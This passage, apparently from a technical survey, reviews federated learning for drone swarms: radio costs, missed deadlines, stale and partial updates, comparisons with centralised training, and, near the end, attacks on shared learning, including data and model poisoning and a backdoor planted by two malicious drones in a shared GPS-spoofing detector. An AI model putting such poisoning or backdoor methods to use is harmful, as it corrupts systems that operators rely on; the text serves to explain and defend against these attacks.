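The savings from federated learning also depend on how often new data arrives. *An Energy and Carbon Footprint Analysis of Distributed and Federated Learning* (2022) distinguishes learning once from a fixed dataset, which devices upload a single time, from continual learning, in which they keep producing and uploading new data. A swarm that learns in flight is doing continual learning, so the comparison for each round is between the images recorded since the last exchange and one model update in each direction. For the object detector, those updates total 32 MB, or about 320 compressed images. A drone that records five images a second produces that many in just over a minute. Federated learning would therefore send roughly a ninth as much data as uploading the images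 if rounds were ten minutes apart, but would save nothing if they were one minute apart.

Instead of sending images or models, each participant in *Distilled One-Shot Federated Learning* (2020) condenses its dataset into a few artificial examples and sends those once. This avoids repeated exchanges of the model, so it saves more communication when the model is larger. The saving was smaller for handwritten digits than for the study's text tasks because the digit network had far fewer parameters. Participants can still switch to ordinary federated learning afterwards to improve the result.

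If training can wait until the swarm lands, the images can be copied then without using any of the mission's radio capacity. Owners who refuse to pool their data, such as the neighbouring farms in Piramuthu's example, would still have reason to accept the extra radio traffic of federated learning.

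## What delay, movement and lost connections do to training

Total traffic and average data rates show whether a link could carry an update, but not whether the update would arrive in time. Suppose the forest drone has 20 seconds to send a 2 MB update. A steady link of one megabit a second delivers it in 16 seconds. Another link carries the same amount of data over an hour, but it alternates between half a minute at two megabits a second and half a minute with no connection while the drone is behind a ridge. If the 20 seconds begin just as this link drops out, the update misses the round.

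### Updates that miss the deadline

An aggregator that waited for every update would move at the pace of the slowest drone, and would stop if one drone disappeared. A common solution, according to *Adaptive Deadline and Batch Layered Synchronized Federated Learning* (2025), is to set a cutoff for each round and combine only the updates that have arrived by then. This wastes the computing done by late devices. It can also bias the model, because the same slow devices may miss the cutoff every time. A drone may be late because of a slow processor as well as a weak radio link, so some systems let a slow device send updates for only the layers of the neural network it has finished.

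Missing updates can slow training and lower accuracy. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Graph Discovery in D2D-Enabled Federated Learning* (2025) simulates 15 devices that learn to read house numbers from uneven data. When randomly chosen devices stopped contributing, performance fell by about 14% with the paper's method, in which devices share some of their data with one another, and by at least 20% with the other methods tested. In a swarm, the drones with the worst reception would drop out most often, so the model would also be biased. An attacker who deliberately disconnected certain drones could cause a similar bias.

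### Competing with control messages

Updates also delay the position reports that keep drones apart. A 2 MB update takes 16 seconds to send at one megabit a second, and a drone that reports its position every 1.5 seconds would have ten reports to send in that time. Drones can instead split the update into packets and send position reports between them. A 1,400-byte packet takes only 11 milliseconds, so a report hardly has to wait, but the update takes longer and is more likely to miss its deadline.

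Drones can also learn to cope with missing messages. In *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity* (2026), each simulated reconnaissance drone uses its memory of earlier messages to predict those that fail to arrive. Across a wide range of link failures, the swarm did almost as well as one with perfect links. A wrong prediction in this task would slow the search somewhat, but it could cause a collision if the drone were predicting a neighbour's position.

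### A leader and five followers

Zeng, Semiari and colleagues (2020) worked out how missed deadlines slow a swarm's training in *Federated Learning in the Sky: Joint Power Allocation and Scheduling with UAV Swarms*. (Liu and colleagues' haze study has the same main title.) In their swarm, a leading drone combines the updates from five followers, which each keep a set distance from it. Each 0.1-second round is split between uploading the 10 kB updates and sending back the combined model. If the split is equal, each transfer has 0.05 seconds and needs 1.6 megabits a second. A follower contributes to the round only if both of its transfers finish on time.

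The drones use directional antennas, which wind and vibration can knock out of alignment. The signal then weakens, transfers take longer and more of them miss the deadline. In the simulations, training took more rounds when the drones wobbled more, and fewer when they had more bandwidth.

The leader cannot spend nearly all of the round on uploads, because it also has to broadcast its speed, heading and the required spacing to the followers. Zeng and colleagues calculate the longest delay each follower's control system can tolerate before the formation becomes unstable. They then choose the transmission power, division of the round and flight speed that minimise the number of rounds, while keeping the delay below that limit with a set probability and staying within an energy budget.

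The speed of convergence, meaning how quickly training approaches the best possible model, is

$$\rho = \frac{\mu}{U} \sum_{i=1}^{I} \frac{N_i}{N} P_i$$

where *I* is the number of followers, $N_i$ the number of samples that follower *i* holds, *N* the total, and $P_i$ the probability that both of that follower's transfers finish on time. The ratio $\mu/U$ is the ideal speed, which the swarm reaches if every transfer is on time. It depends on the shape of the error that training reduces: $\mu$ is a lower limit on how sharply the error curves and *U* an upper limit. Each round multiplies the remaining error by $1-\rho$, so reducing it to a fraction $\delta$ of its starting value takes $\ln\delta / \ln(1-\rho)$ rounds, rounded up.

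Suppose the ideal speed is 0.1 and the aim is to cut the error a hundredfold.

| Updates that arrive on time | Speed | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 44 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 56 |
| 60% | 0.06 | 75 |
| 30% | 0.03 | 152 |

With rounds of 30 seconds, 44 rounds take 22 minutes and 75 take 37.5 minutes, so missed deadlines alone could make training last longer than a half-hour flight.

The number of rounds also depends on how many samples the late drone holds. If the lake, town and forest drones hold 10%, 30% and 60% of the samples, and only the forest drone misses half of its deadlines, the swarm needs 64 rounds. If only the lake drone misses half, the swarm needs 47.

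With 1 MHz of bandwidth per link, Zeng and colleagues' joint design needed up to 35% fewer rounds than a swarm that divided each round in the same way but set its transmission powers at random. The advantage shrank as bandwidth grew, because nearly every transfer then arrived on time under any design. Few engineers would choose powers at random, so the saving over a sensible simple rule would probably be smaller.

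### Why the round counts are optimistic

The formula assumes that the error is strongly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point and no flat stretches. A neural network's error has many valleys and plateaus, so the formula's guarantee does not apply to a fire detector or a neural-network policy.

The proof may also set the speed too high. It finds an upper limit on the speed at which training is sure to converge, but its last steps replace that limit with a simpler, larger expression and set the speed equal to it. The round counts are therefore a best case.

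The size of the gap depends on how uneven the data are. One constant in the proof limits how steep the error can be on one drone's data compared with everyone's, and the simplified formula sets it to 1, its smallest possible value. If it were 2 and everything else stayed the same, the guaranteed speed with 60% of updates on time would fall from 0.06 to 0.02, and cutting the error a hundredfold would take 228 rounds instead of 75. The formula matched Zeng and colleagues' simulations to within 5%, so this optimistic assumption caused little error in the settings they tried.

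Their updates are also very small. At four bytes per parameter, 10 kB holds 2,500 parameters, whereas the nano-drones in *Tiny-DroNeRF* exchange updates about 50 to 470 times as large. Sending even the smallest of those in 0.05 seconds would take 83 megabits a second. The transfers also fill the whole 0.1-second round, leaving no time for training. The basic argument still holds, because the formula works for rounds of any length once the probability of meeting the deadline is known.

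### Combining updates on the way

Zeng and colleagues assume that every follower can reach the leader directly. In a larger swarm, updates have to pass through other drones, and each hop adds delay. *Delay and Overhead Efficient Transmission Scheduling for Federated Learning in UAV Swarms* (Hoang, Truong and colleagues, 2024) proposes a schedule for these transfers. The aggregator is the drone with the fewest hops to the drone farthest from it. The outermost drones send first. Each relay waits for the updates from the drones behind it, adds its own and forwards the sum as a single message.

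Suppose the forest drone is the aggregator and the lake drone can reach it only through the town drone. The lake drone multiplies its parameter, 4.0, by its weight of 0.1 and sends 0.4. The town drone adds 0.3 × 2.0 and sends 1.0. The forest drone adds 0.6 × 1.0 and gets 1.6, the same result as ordinary federated averaging. This takes two messages, while forwarding the lake drone's update separately would take three. Hoang and colleagues' rule would make the town drone the aggregator, so both updates could arrive in one time slot.

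For any swarm, the schedule uses the minimum number of messages, one fewer than the number of drones. With 400 simulated drones, it produced up to 71% less traffic than sending each update separately along the shortest path, and 96% less than a scheme in which drones exchange models with their neighbours. These figures exclude the messages that carry the combined model back.

The schedule assumes that the drones stay in place and their links never change. Hoang and colleagues scattered their drones over a square kilometre with a radio range of 150 m, so an update needs at least five hops to get from a corner to the centre. If each hop took 16 seconds, as for a 2 MB update at one megabit a second, the update would take 80 seconds to arrive. A drone flying at 10 metres a second would cover 800 m in that time and could be far out of range of the relay meant to receive its update. Because each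 relay waits for every update it is due to receive, one missing drone could also hold up all the drones on its path to the aggregator. If a relay's combined message were lost, every update in it would be lost too.

### Rounds that end early

A semi-synchronous system limits how long it waits for updates but lets the length of each round vary. In *SFedXL*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) simulated a drone that acts as aggregator for ten others and picks five of them each round. The aggregator stops waiting once it has received a set number of updates or reached a time limit.

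An aggregator that requires fewer updates waits until the time limit less often, but each combined model then draws on less data. Each drone's probability of dropping out of a round lay between 0 and 50%. At the average of 25%, all five updates would arrive in only 24% of rounds, so an aggregator that required all of them would wait until the time limit in the other 76%. One that required four would have enough in 63% of rounds, and one that required three would have enough in 90%.

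Slow drones cause the same waiting even when their links work, so Zhao and colleagues group drones by speed and pick a whole group at a time. If two of the ten drones are too slow to meet the time limit, a random selection of five includes at least one of them 78% of the time. If the aggregator instead chooses at random between the fastest five and the slowest five, this falls to 50%. The slow drones are still selected in some rounds, which reduces the bias against them. In tests on two image collections, grouping alone cut training time by 8% to 17% and raised accuracy by 0.2 to 4.3 percentage points.

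The researchers also let each drone freeze layers that had almost stopped changing and stop training or sending them. With both measures, training took 17% to 26% less time and used 36% to 48% less traffic than federated averaging, with about the same or slightly better accuracy.

The complete system is slower than federated averaging because the drones also train on unlabelled images. When 5% of a set of satellite photographs had labels, accuracy rose from 66% to 83%, but 100 rounds took 190 minutes instead of 90. The extra time could be worthwhile for a swarm that has nobody to label its images, though not within one flight. The simulation gave each drone 50 MHz of bandwidth, 50 times as much as each link had in Zeng and colleagues' main comparison, so it tests dropouts and slow processors more than crowded radio channels.

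### Rounds that do not wait

In asynchronous learning, the aggregator combines updates at fixed intervals from whichever drones it can reach. The others keep training from the last shared model they received. No drone is idle, but some updates are stale, meaning they are based on a shared model that has since changed.

A stale update can make the shared model worse whether a drone sends its parameters or only the change in them. Suppose the forest drone receives a parameter of 2.0, trains it to 1.0 and then loses contact. By the time it returns, the other drones have moved the shared value to 0.8, which is close to the best value. If the aggregator averages in the forest drone's 1.0 with a weight of 0.6, the shared value goes back up to 0.92. If the drone sends its change of −1.0 instead, the same weight takes the shared value down to 0.2.

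The survey *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026) reports that asynchronous learning can, in theory, match the convergence rate and accuracy of synchronous learning if no update is older than a fixed limit. In practice, stale updates may still slow training. When a drone disconnects for an unknown time, no such limit holds unless the aggregator discards the update the drone returns with.

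Choosing the limit involves a trade-off. *UAV-Enabled Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2024) simulates one drone collecting updates from devices on the ground. A looser limit gave the drone time to fly closer to each device, so the updates arrived with less distortion. When the devices were close together, the drone had good links without detours, and a tighter limit led to faster learning.

In *AirComp-Assisted Asynchronous Federated Learning for UAV Swarms*, Huang, Li and colleagues tested asynchronous rounds in a swarm where some drones gather data and others combine the models. The longer ago a drone last received the shared model, the less weight its update gets. In round 10, for example, an update from a drone that last received the model in round 5 gets half the weight it would have without this reduction.

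The researchers wanted to keep the useful parts of old updates, because a drone that has been out of contact has often trained on more data. Before sending its model, each drone compares every layer with the same layer of the latest shared model. It keeps the layers that point in a similar direction and replaces the rest with the shared version. The required similarity, where 1 means the same direction, rises from 0.5 to 0.9 during training. The table shows how long each system took to reach a given accuracy. The paper gives no unit of time, so only the ratios are informative.

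| Accuracy | Synchronous | Asynchronous | Asynchronous with layer replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 70% | 16.1 | 13.5 | 11.0 |
| 90% | 62.0 | 31.0 | 27.0 |

Most of the gain at 90% comes from not waiting, and a smaller part comes from layer replacement. Part of the advantage is due to the simulation's setup, which adds 30 seconds to synchronous rounds for resending. After enough rounds, all the systems reached similar accuracy.

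Layer replacement relies on drones having similar data, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge when they derive it. With uneven data, a layer may differ from the shared model because the drone has learned something new. If only the forest drone has seen a fire, replacing the layer could erase what it learned about fires.

The simulated model also has 1.88 billion parameters, which each drone sends in 30 seconds by over-the-air computation. An ordinary digital link would need about two gigabits a second to send that many parameters in the same time, at four bytes each. The timings would be more convincing with a model that a drone could plausibly train and send.

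Clusters can combine synchronous and asynchronous training. The survey describes a scheme that groups participants by speed, with synchronous rounds inside each group and asynchronous updates between groups. In a similar scheme for drones by Mahmood and colleagues, cluster heads wait for their members but upload to the cloud server at different times. Each upload counts towards the round it came from, and version checks stop the server from merging incompatible models.

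### Updates with missing pieces

Under a deadline, an update counts as either received or missing, but a radio link often delivers only part of one. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2026), in *Asynchronous Decentralized Federated Learning over Lossy Wireless Links*, simulated peers that send their models in packets of 1,400 bytes and never resend lost packets. One of their image networks has 592,000 parameters and takes about 1,700 packets to send. Even if only one packet in a thousand went missing, fewer than one update in five would arrive complete.

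A peer can fill the gaps left by lost packets with its own parameters, but this weakens the influence of neighbours with poor links. Suppose the town drone's parameter is 2.0 and the forest drone's is 1.0. If half of the forest drone's packets arrive, the filled-in version averages 1.5, which halves the difference between the two drones. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya correct for this by dividing each neighbour's weight by the share of its packets that usually arrive, which would double the forest drone's weight. They also give older updates less weight, so an update two seconds older than the newest counts for about two thirds as much.

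The experiments used 20 peers with very uneven data, drawn from handwritten letters and digits. The middle row of the table shows the best of the other methods, modified to fill gaps.

| Treatment of incomplete updates | Accuracy with 10% of packets lost | Accuracy with 50% lost |
|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 29.7% | 29.7% |
| Fill the gaps | 72.0% | 67.3% |
| Fill the gaps and correct the weights | 74.9% | 73.2% |

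Discarding incomplete updates gave the same poor result at both loss rates because no update arrived whole, so each peer effectively trained alone. The correction helped more on small colour photographs, where it beat the next-best method by about ten points when half the packets were lost. It made no difference on the letters and digits when the peers formed a ring, probably because information spreads slowly when each peer has only two neighbours, whatever the weights.

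Stale updates reduced accuracy less than lost packets did under the uncorrected methods. When the average age of an update rose from 1.09 to 1.96 seconds, accuracy fell by 1.8 points. The simulator timestamps all updates with one common clock, but real drones would need clocks that agree closely enough to compare ages.

Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya rule out resending lost packets because of tight limits on delay. This makes sense for control messages, but model updates can often wait. If 10% of packets are lost, resending them until they arrive adds only about 11% to the traffic, although at 50% loss the traffic doubles. A swarm that trains for ten minutes between exchanges could usually handle that. The simulation also fixes which peers can reach one another and assumes that packets are lost independently. A drone that flies behind a hill loses every packet until it comes out again, and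 neither corrected weights nor resending will get its update through before then.

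## Whether shared training produces better swarms

Shared training is worth the radio traffic only if the swarm performs better than one trained another way. Few studies test this directly. The broadest comparison is *Benchmarking control strategies for UAV swarms* (Ali, Maqsood and colleagues, 2026).

### Three ways to train, two tasks

Ali and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train swarms for target search and coordinated navigation. They compared centralised training, in which one learner uses all the drones' experience, with decentralised training, in which each drone learns alone, and with federated learning. They measured total training time, speed of convergence, reward gained per interaction, stability, final reward, generalisation, transfer to new settings, and scalability.

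| Measure | Centralised | Decentralised | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs to converge | 1,800 ± 82 | 2,400 ± 96 | 1,950 ± 89 |
| Transfer to new settings | 64.9% | 81.0% | 88.6% |
| Reward lost when the swarm grows from 8 to 36 drones | 75.7% | 64.3% | 55.6% |

Centralised learning reached the highest final reward, 26.31, but federated learning came within about 3% of it, at 25.48. Centralised learning also gained the most reward per 1,000 interactions, 2.46 points compared with 1.78 for decentralised learning. Federated learning needed 150 (8%) more epochs than centralised learning, a difference of less than twice the variation in either figure. The two methods differ much more when the setting or the size of the swarm changes.

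Every method lost more than half of its reward when the swarm grew from 8 drones to 36. If the final rewards are those of the eight-drone swarms, the reward with 36 drones would be about 6.4 for centralised learning and about 11.3, almost twice as much, for federated learning.

Some of this loss may come from the task itself. If the reward is counted per drone and the number of targets stays the same, 36 drones split the targets that eight would have found, so even a perfect swarm's reward per drone would fall by 78%. The ranking of the three methods is therefore more informative than the size of their losses.

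The benchmark compares training methods, not when training takes place. Engineers could run federated learning among simulated drones on the ground and load the finished policy before take-off. The federated advantage in transfer would then be a reason to change how a swarm trains before flight, and the drones would not need to send updates in the air.

### What "centralised" means

The term "centralised" covers two different designs, a single controller for the whole swarm and the centralised training with decentralised execution described earlier, in which the drones share only a critic.

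A single controller has trouble with large swarms. In *Network Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Consensus Control of Quadcopters* (Mahran, Gamal and colleagues, 2026), the controller needs $N^2 + N$ inputs for *N* drones, which is 72 for eight drones and 1,332 for 36. In the paper's distributed design, each drone observes only two neighbours, so its policy has the same number of inputs in a swarm of any size.

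Mahran and colleagues trained both designs on three simulated drones that had to gather at a common point. The distributed drones took 3.7 seconds on average and the centrally controlled ones 3.6 seconds. This near-tie is weak evidence about the two designs, because in a swarm of three, each drone's two neighbours are the only other drones.

The team then copied the three distributed policies to larger swarms without retraining. The spread in the table is a drone's typical distance from the swarm's average position.

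| Drones | Time to settle | Remaining spread |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.06 minutes | 0.1 cm |
| 20 | 0.94 minutes | 1.2 cm |
| 100 | 12.5 minutes | 16 cm |
| 250 | 32.2 minutes | 64 cm |

The policies still worked with 250 drones, but the swarm took about 500 times as long to settle as with three. Each drone has only two neighbours, so information has to pass from one drone to the next around a ring. A small drone's battery would probably run out before the largest swarm had settled. The scaling test also replaced the drones with massless points that can overlap, whereas 250 real drones could not gather within 64 cm of one another. The test shows that a learned rule can carry over to a much larger group, but it does not show that 250 real drones could fly this way.

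A shared critic avoids the problem of choosing every drone's action at once. In *Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Swarm Trajectory Planning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026), after about 150,000 training steps with a shared critic, more than 95% of simulated drones reached their destinations before a deadline. Drones that learned independently improved at first and then got worse, which is the instability that Ding and colleagues warn of. This is consistent with the benchmark, where decentralised learning converged slowly.

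The largest reported advantage of federated learning over centralised learning came from a comparison with a single controller. *Federated Agentic AI for Wireless Networks* (2026) simulated drones that learned to choose defences against radio jamming. With ten drones, federated learning reduced the defence cost by about 69.6% compared with centralised learning. The paper attributes the gap to the number of joint actions the central learner had to consider. The usual way of training before flight uses a shared critic, which would have avoided much of that difficulty, so the result is only weak evidence against it.

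### When drones see different things

Shared training can give good results on average but still depend strongly on how similar the drones' data are. In *Distributed Learning for UAV Swarms*, Hu, Ren and colleagues (2024) measured this dependence for image recognition by dividing standard image collections among 100 simulated drones. Each drone held a random share of the images in the even version, and images from only four of the ten classes in the uneven version. The table gives the shared model's accuracy for plain federated averaging and three variants.

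| Method | Satellite images, even | Satellite images, uneven | Everyday objects, even | Everyday objects, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 85.1% | 71.2% | 71.0% | 48.6% |
| FedProx | 85.2% | 75.7% | 71.1% | 46.8% |
| FedOpt | 80.6% | 73.5% | 68.8% | 57.6% |
| MOON | 84.4% | 67.4% | 72.0% | 43.0% |

FedProx penalises a drone's model for moving far from the shared one. FedOpt changes how the server applies the combined update, using a running average of past updates. MOON pushes the features each drone's model extracts from an image towards those the shared model extracts. All three were designed to improve on plain averaging. With uneven data, FedProx did better than plain averaging on the satellite images and slightly worse on the everyday objects, while MOON did worse on both. On handwritten digits, uneven data reduced every method's accuracy by less than two percentage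 points, so results on digits are a poor guide to how much accuracy a swarm would lose on harder images.

Hu and colleagues consider FedProx the most stable choice overall. FedOpt also has a good claim, since with uneven data it beat plain averaging on both collections in the table, by nine points on everyday objects. It did worse than plain averaging when the data were even, so an engineer would need to know roughly how uneven a swarm's data will be before choosing between the two. Mahmood and colleagues try to reduce the problem of uneven data by grouping drones that see similar things into domain-aware clusters.

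### When safe experience is scarce

The usual argument for adding participants is that each one brings its own data. Huang and colleagues, whose cluster heads change at random (not the Huang who led the study of asynchronous rounds), tested what happens when participants don't bring their own data. In a chemical leak or a wildfire, a flight to collect experience can destroy a drone, so the number of these flights is limited no matter how many drones the team owns.

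In this design, only a few drones in each cluster fly during a round, and their experience goes into a pool that the whole cluster shares. A chosen number of learners train on small batches from the pool, and the clusters combine the updates in the usual two stages. Because the amount of new experience per round is fixed, extra learners add computing power but no data.

Huang and colleagues ran this design on two simulated tasks:

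- **Chemical leak.** The danger depends mainly on where a drone is relative to the source. Drones soon learn to reach their destination, and most of the later learning consists of finding safer and shorter approaches.
- **Wildfire.** Drones have to intercept a fire at high speed and control their acceleration, so they cannot stop or turn at once. The danger depends on speed as well as position, and hovering too long can be fatal. Success stays rare through most of the training.

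Adding learners mostly led them to train on the same experiences. The study measures this by dividing the number of different experiences drawn by the total number of draws. For example, if eight learners each draw eight experiences and 48 of the 64 are different, the ratio is 0.75. In the simulations, the ratio fell steadily as the number of learners rose from 8 to 64. It fell more sharply, by over 60% on average, when the batch size rose from 8 to 256.

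In the chemical task, neither the number of learners nor this ratio predicted success (both correlations were below 0.05). A better predictor was whether training concentrated on the few experiences that move the policy towards completing the task, which Huang and colleagues call key experiences. These were mostly successes and near-successes in the wildfire task, and mostly corrections of a bad approach in the chemical task.

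The learners drew an experience more often if the policy's estimate of its value had been far off. Key enrichment is the share of key experiences among these high-error experiences minus their share of the whole pool. If key experiences make up 10% of the high-error group and 4% of the pool, key enrichment is 0.06. The rank correlation between key enrichment and the final success rate was 0.37 in the chemical task and 0.70 in the wildfire task. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rose together.

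Replaying high-error experiences more often gave success rates two to five times as high as drawing at random in the wildfire task, and improved them by 8% to 15% in the chemical task. Changing the batch size altered success by about 10% to 18%. Changing the number of learners had a smaller and less consistent effect, and every extra learner used more energy for computing and radio.

Key enrichment is hard to use as a control because Huang and colleagues identified the key experiences after training, using criteria they wrote for each task. A swarm would not have those labels during a mission. The correlations also come from comparing different settings of the same system, so they do not prove that raising enrichment would raise success.

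The result contradicts the usual argument for more participants only when the extra drones collect no data. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) covers the opposite situation, with up to 96 real robots that handle objects. Each robot collected data for a fixed time, so a larger fleet gathered more experience, and results generally improved. On a phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, or from 25 failures in 120 trials to two. The robots tested had not contributed any training data.

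Like the learners of Huang and colleagues, the fleet gained from being selective. When a robot failed, the system took up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end of the attempt, searched the successful attempts for similar moments, and trained more often on those moments. This requires only a record of whether each attempt succeeded, not labels for key experiences.

The fleet is very different from a swarm in flight. The robots sent their recordings to the cloud, where one system trained the policy, so this is central training on pooled data, not federated learning. People marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the objects afterwards. In a wildfire, people cannot reset the scene, and a drone that fails may not be available for another attempt.

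### Learning a new area without losing the old one

A swarm that keeps training also risks catastrophic forgetting. For example, the drone base stations studied by Lai lose what they learned in cities as they adapt to the countryside. Lai proposes a remedy that doesn't require stored data from earlier training.

The remedy uses the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the error fastest. Training moves the parameters the opposite way. When the swarm finishes with one area, the server stores a gradient for it, $g_{\text{old}}$. Later, while the swarm trains in a new area, the server combines the drones' gradients into $g_{\text{new}}$ and checks whether the two conflict. They do if their product $g_{\text{new}} \cdot g_{\text{old}}$ is negative, because a step that helps in the new area would then raise the error in the old one. In that case, the server removes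 the conflicting part:

$$g' = g_{\text{new}} - \frac{g_{\text{new}} \cdot g_{\text{old}}}{\lVert g_{\text{old}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{old}}$$

For example, a policy with two parameters might have a stored city gradient of (1, 0) and a new countryside gradient of (−0.5, 1). Their dot product is −0.5, so they conflict. The corrected gradient is (0, 1), which leaves the city error unchanged for a small step. Progress in the countryside is slower, because each step now reduces the error there by 1.0 times the step size instead of 1.25.

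The guarantee holds only for small steps and while the stored gradient still describes the old area. After hundreds of updates, the parameters may have moved far from where the server measured the gradient. A policy that had fully learned the city would also have a gradient close to zero there, so the gradient's direction could be mostly noise.

Lai tested the method on four simulated drones over an area of 2 by 2 km. The drones trained for 100 episodes each in a city, a suburb and the countryside, and Lai compared their performance after the whole sequence with their original performance in the city. With 40 to 120 users on the ground, performance barely changed. With 140 users, total throughput fell by about 12.86 megabits a second, or roughly 0.09 megabits a second per user. Lai counts 1 megabit a second per user as adequate service.

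The same test provides little evidence that the protection against forgetting was needed. A version without it did not consistently lose its city skills. That version improved at 60 users and again at 140, where the full system got worse. Lai attributes these gains to uncontrolled drift in the parameters and accepts that strict protection leaves too little freedom to adapt in a crowded network. That may be right, but if forgetting had been severe, removing the protection should have caused clear losses.

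Lai's system compares better during training. When the swarm moved from the city to the suburb, total reward and the worst-served user's data rate both fell under plain federated training, while Lai's system kept more than 95% of users above the minimum data rate. A common alternative, which penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks, helped only a little and slowed adaptation. These results show that Lai's system adapts more smoothly to a new area, which is a different benefit from remembering the old one.

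The way the server weights gradients may work against sharing rare experience. It gives each drone's gradient a weight based on how closely its direction matches the average of all the gradients, with a minimum of 0.01. Replacing this with plain averaging raised throughput but made users' data rates much less equal. In a fire-watching swarm, though, the only drone that had seen a fire could have the most unusual gradient and therefore the least influence.

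### Simulation, bench and flight

The studies that compare training methods side by side are nearly all simulations. Tests on real hardware usually answer a narrower question.

| Where the test took place | Examples | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Ali and colleagues, Mahran and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, Lai | Reward, success or forgetting under different kinds of training |
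| Standard images divided among simulated drones | Hu and colleagues | Accuracy of a shared model |
| Bench hardware | Yu and colleagues, *Tiny-DroNeRF* | Whether a small computer can do the training, and how fast |
| Real robots other than drones | *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Success after pooling experience |
| Flight | Zhou and colleagues, Hickling and colleagues | Behaviour of policies trained before take-off |

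Methods that perform similarly in simulation can perform differently on real drones. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) compared a racing policy trained by competition with another policy trained in the same simulator. Neither crashed in simulation. On identical real drones, the competitively trained policy failed and collided much less often, and its average speed differed from the simulated speed by 0.43 metres a second, compared with 0.76 for the other. The benchmark's 3% gap in simulated reward between centralised and federated learning is therefore too small to show which would fly better. The gap of almost 24 points in transfer is stronger evidence, but it also needs a test on real drones.

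Training before flight has a far better record in real flights than training during flight. In *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) flew five drones through indoor and outdoor courses without any radio messages between them. Only the leader knew the route. The followers did not know which drone was the leader, and used laser scanners to stay near their neighbours and avoid obstacles. The researchers trained the followers' policy in simulation. They did not give it the drone's own position, which could have tied it to one map, or reward it for matching the neighbours' direction, which would have weakened the effect of a turn by the leader. The drones need no bandwidth to share learning updates or even positions, but if the leader were lost, the others would have no destination.

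None of the flights in the table tested federated learning. The federated systems ran in simulation or on ground computers, and the drones in the flight tests did not update their policies in the air. The flight results show that training beforehand can work, but not that it works better than learning during a mission.

Simulated comparisons can be biased in either direction. They often leave out lost links, which favours methods that need to communicate. They can also hide the main benefit of learning in flight, which is correcting the simulator's errors. Continued training on real flights might have fixed the overshooting of Hickling and colleagues' drone, but a benchmark that trains and tests in the same simulator has no such error to correct.

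An earlier experiment with robots comes closest to testing both effects. In *Federated Reinforcement Learning for Collective Navigation of Robotic Swarms*, Na, Rouček and colleagues (2022) trained policies under a communication limit, then tested them in a different environment and on real robots. The federated policies carried over better than those from the other training strategies, but the others did worse because they had to train over the same limited connection. A policy fully trained on a ground computer before the mission would not have faced that limit.

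## How shared learning can be attacked

Federated learning keeps each drone's recordings on board, so an eavesdropper who picks up the swarm's radio traffic gets model parameters instead of video, and there is no central store of images to steal. But each drone also uses a model built partly from other participants' updates, and plain federated averaging does not check those updates. Federated learning therefore exposes less data than streaming video to a central computer, but gives an attacker more opportunities than training between flights, which needs no updates in the air.

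### Risks that any radio-linked swarm faces

*A Survey of UAV Communication Networks* (2026) covers jamming and eavesdropping, two attacks that work whether or not the drones are learning. In jamming, a hostile transmitter disrupts the link, causing lost packets, delays and unstable control. A jammer that transmits only when a drone does is harder to find than one that transmits constantly. Eavesdropping is easy because drones transmit in the open air, usually with a clear line of sight to the listener, and often fly planned routes.

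Attackers can also jam or fake the satellite signals that drones use for positioning. Civilian GPS signals carry no proof of where they came from, so a receiver may accept a fake signal and report the wrong position. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) cites a press report that GPS jamming made 46 drones fall during a show in Hong Kong, causing about HK$1 million in damage.

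In *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also describe insider attacks and intrusions that spread from drone to drone. Limited computing power and constantly changing links make both harder to stop.

A jammer that blocks position reports also blocks the model updates that drones share. *Improving resilience in federated learning against data poisoning and network disruption*, a master's thesis on drone swarms, reports that network attacks delayed training by 426 seconds and that defences cut the delay to 180 seconds.

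### Risks that shared learning adds

The table lists the risks that come with sending updates, and what remains of each if the swarm trains before flight.

| Risk | What the attacker needs | Possible effect | If the swarm trained before flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data or updates | Control of a participant or of its training data | A worse model on every drone, or a hidden fault | Possible only on the ground |
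| Impostor participant | A participant's credentials | False updates, and a copy of the shared model | An impostor could still send false position and task messages |
| Private data inferred from updates | Access to a drone's updates, and a vulnerable type of model | Reconstructed images or sensor readings | The drones send no updates |
| Compromised aggregator | Control of the ground station, leading drone or cluster head | A corrupted model on every drone | A compromised ground station could still misdirect the drones |
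| Loss of the one drone that knows a rare class | A way to cut that drone's link | A shared model that fails on that class | The others keep a model that already covers it |

### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) distinguishes between data poisoning, which corrupts the examples a participant learns from, and model poisoning, which corrupts the learning process or the update directly. According to *Back to the Drawing Board*, by Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), data poisoning requires no access to the participant's software, so an attacker can reach more participants, but each compromised participant does less harm. Model poisoning requires control of the device and can produce far more damaging updates.

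Either kind can make the whole model worse or plant a backdoor, a fault that appears only on inputs with a particular feature. The operator may not notice a small general loss of accuracy, because they don't know how accurate the model would otherwise have been. The loss can also be large. *Secure UAV-assisted Federated Learning* (2025) simulated training on simple images, with one participant turning malicious a fifth of the way through. Without a defence, accuracy dropped sharply and stayed erratic.

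A backdoor can do serious harm while barely changing overall accuracy. In *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks*, Jedrzejczak, Walther and colleagues (2026) simulated ten drones training a shared detector of counterfeit GPS signals. An attacker controlled two of the drones and used them to teach the detector to accept counterfeits with a certain feature, called "marked" in the table.

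| Measure | All ten honest | Two malicious, plain averaging | Two malicious, weighted by reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
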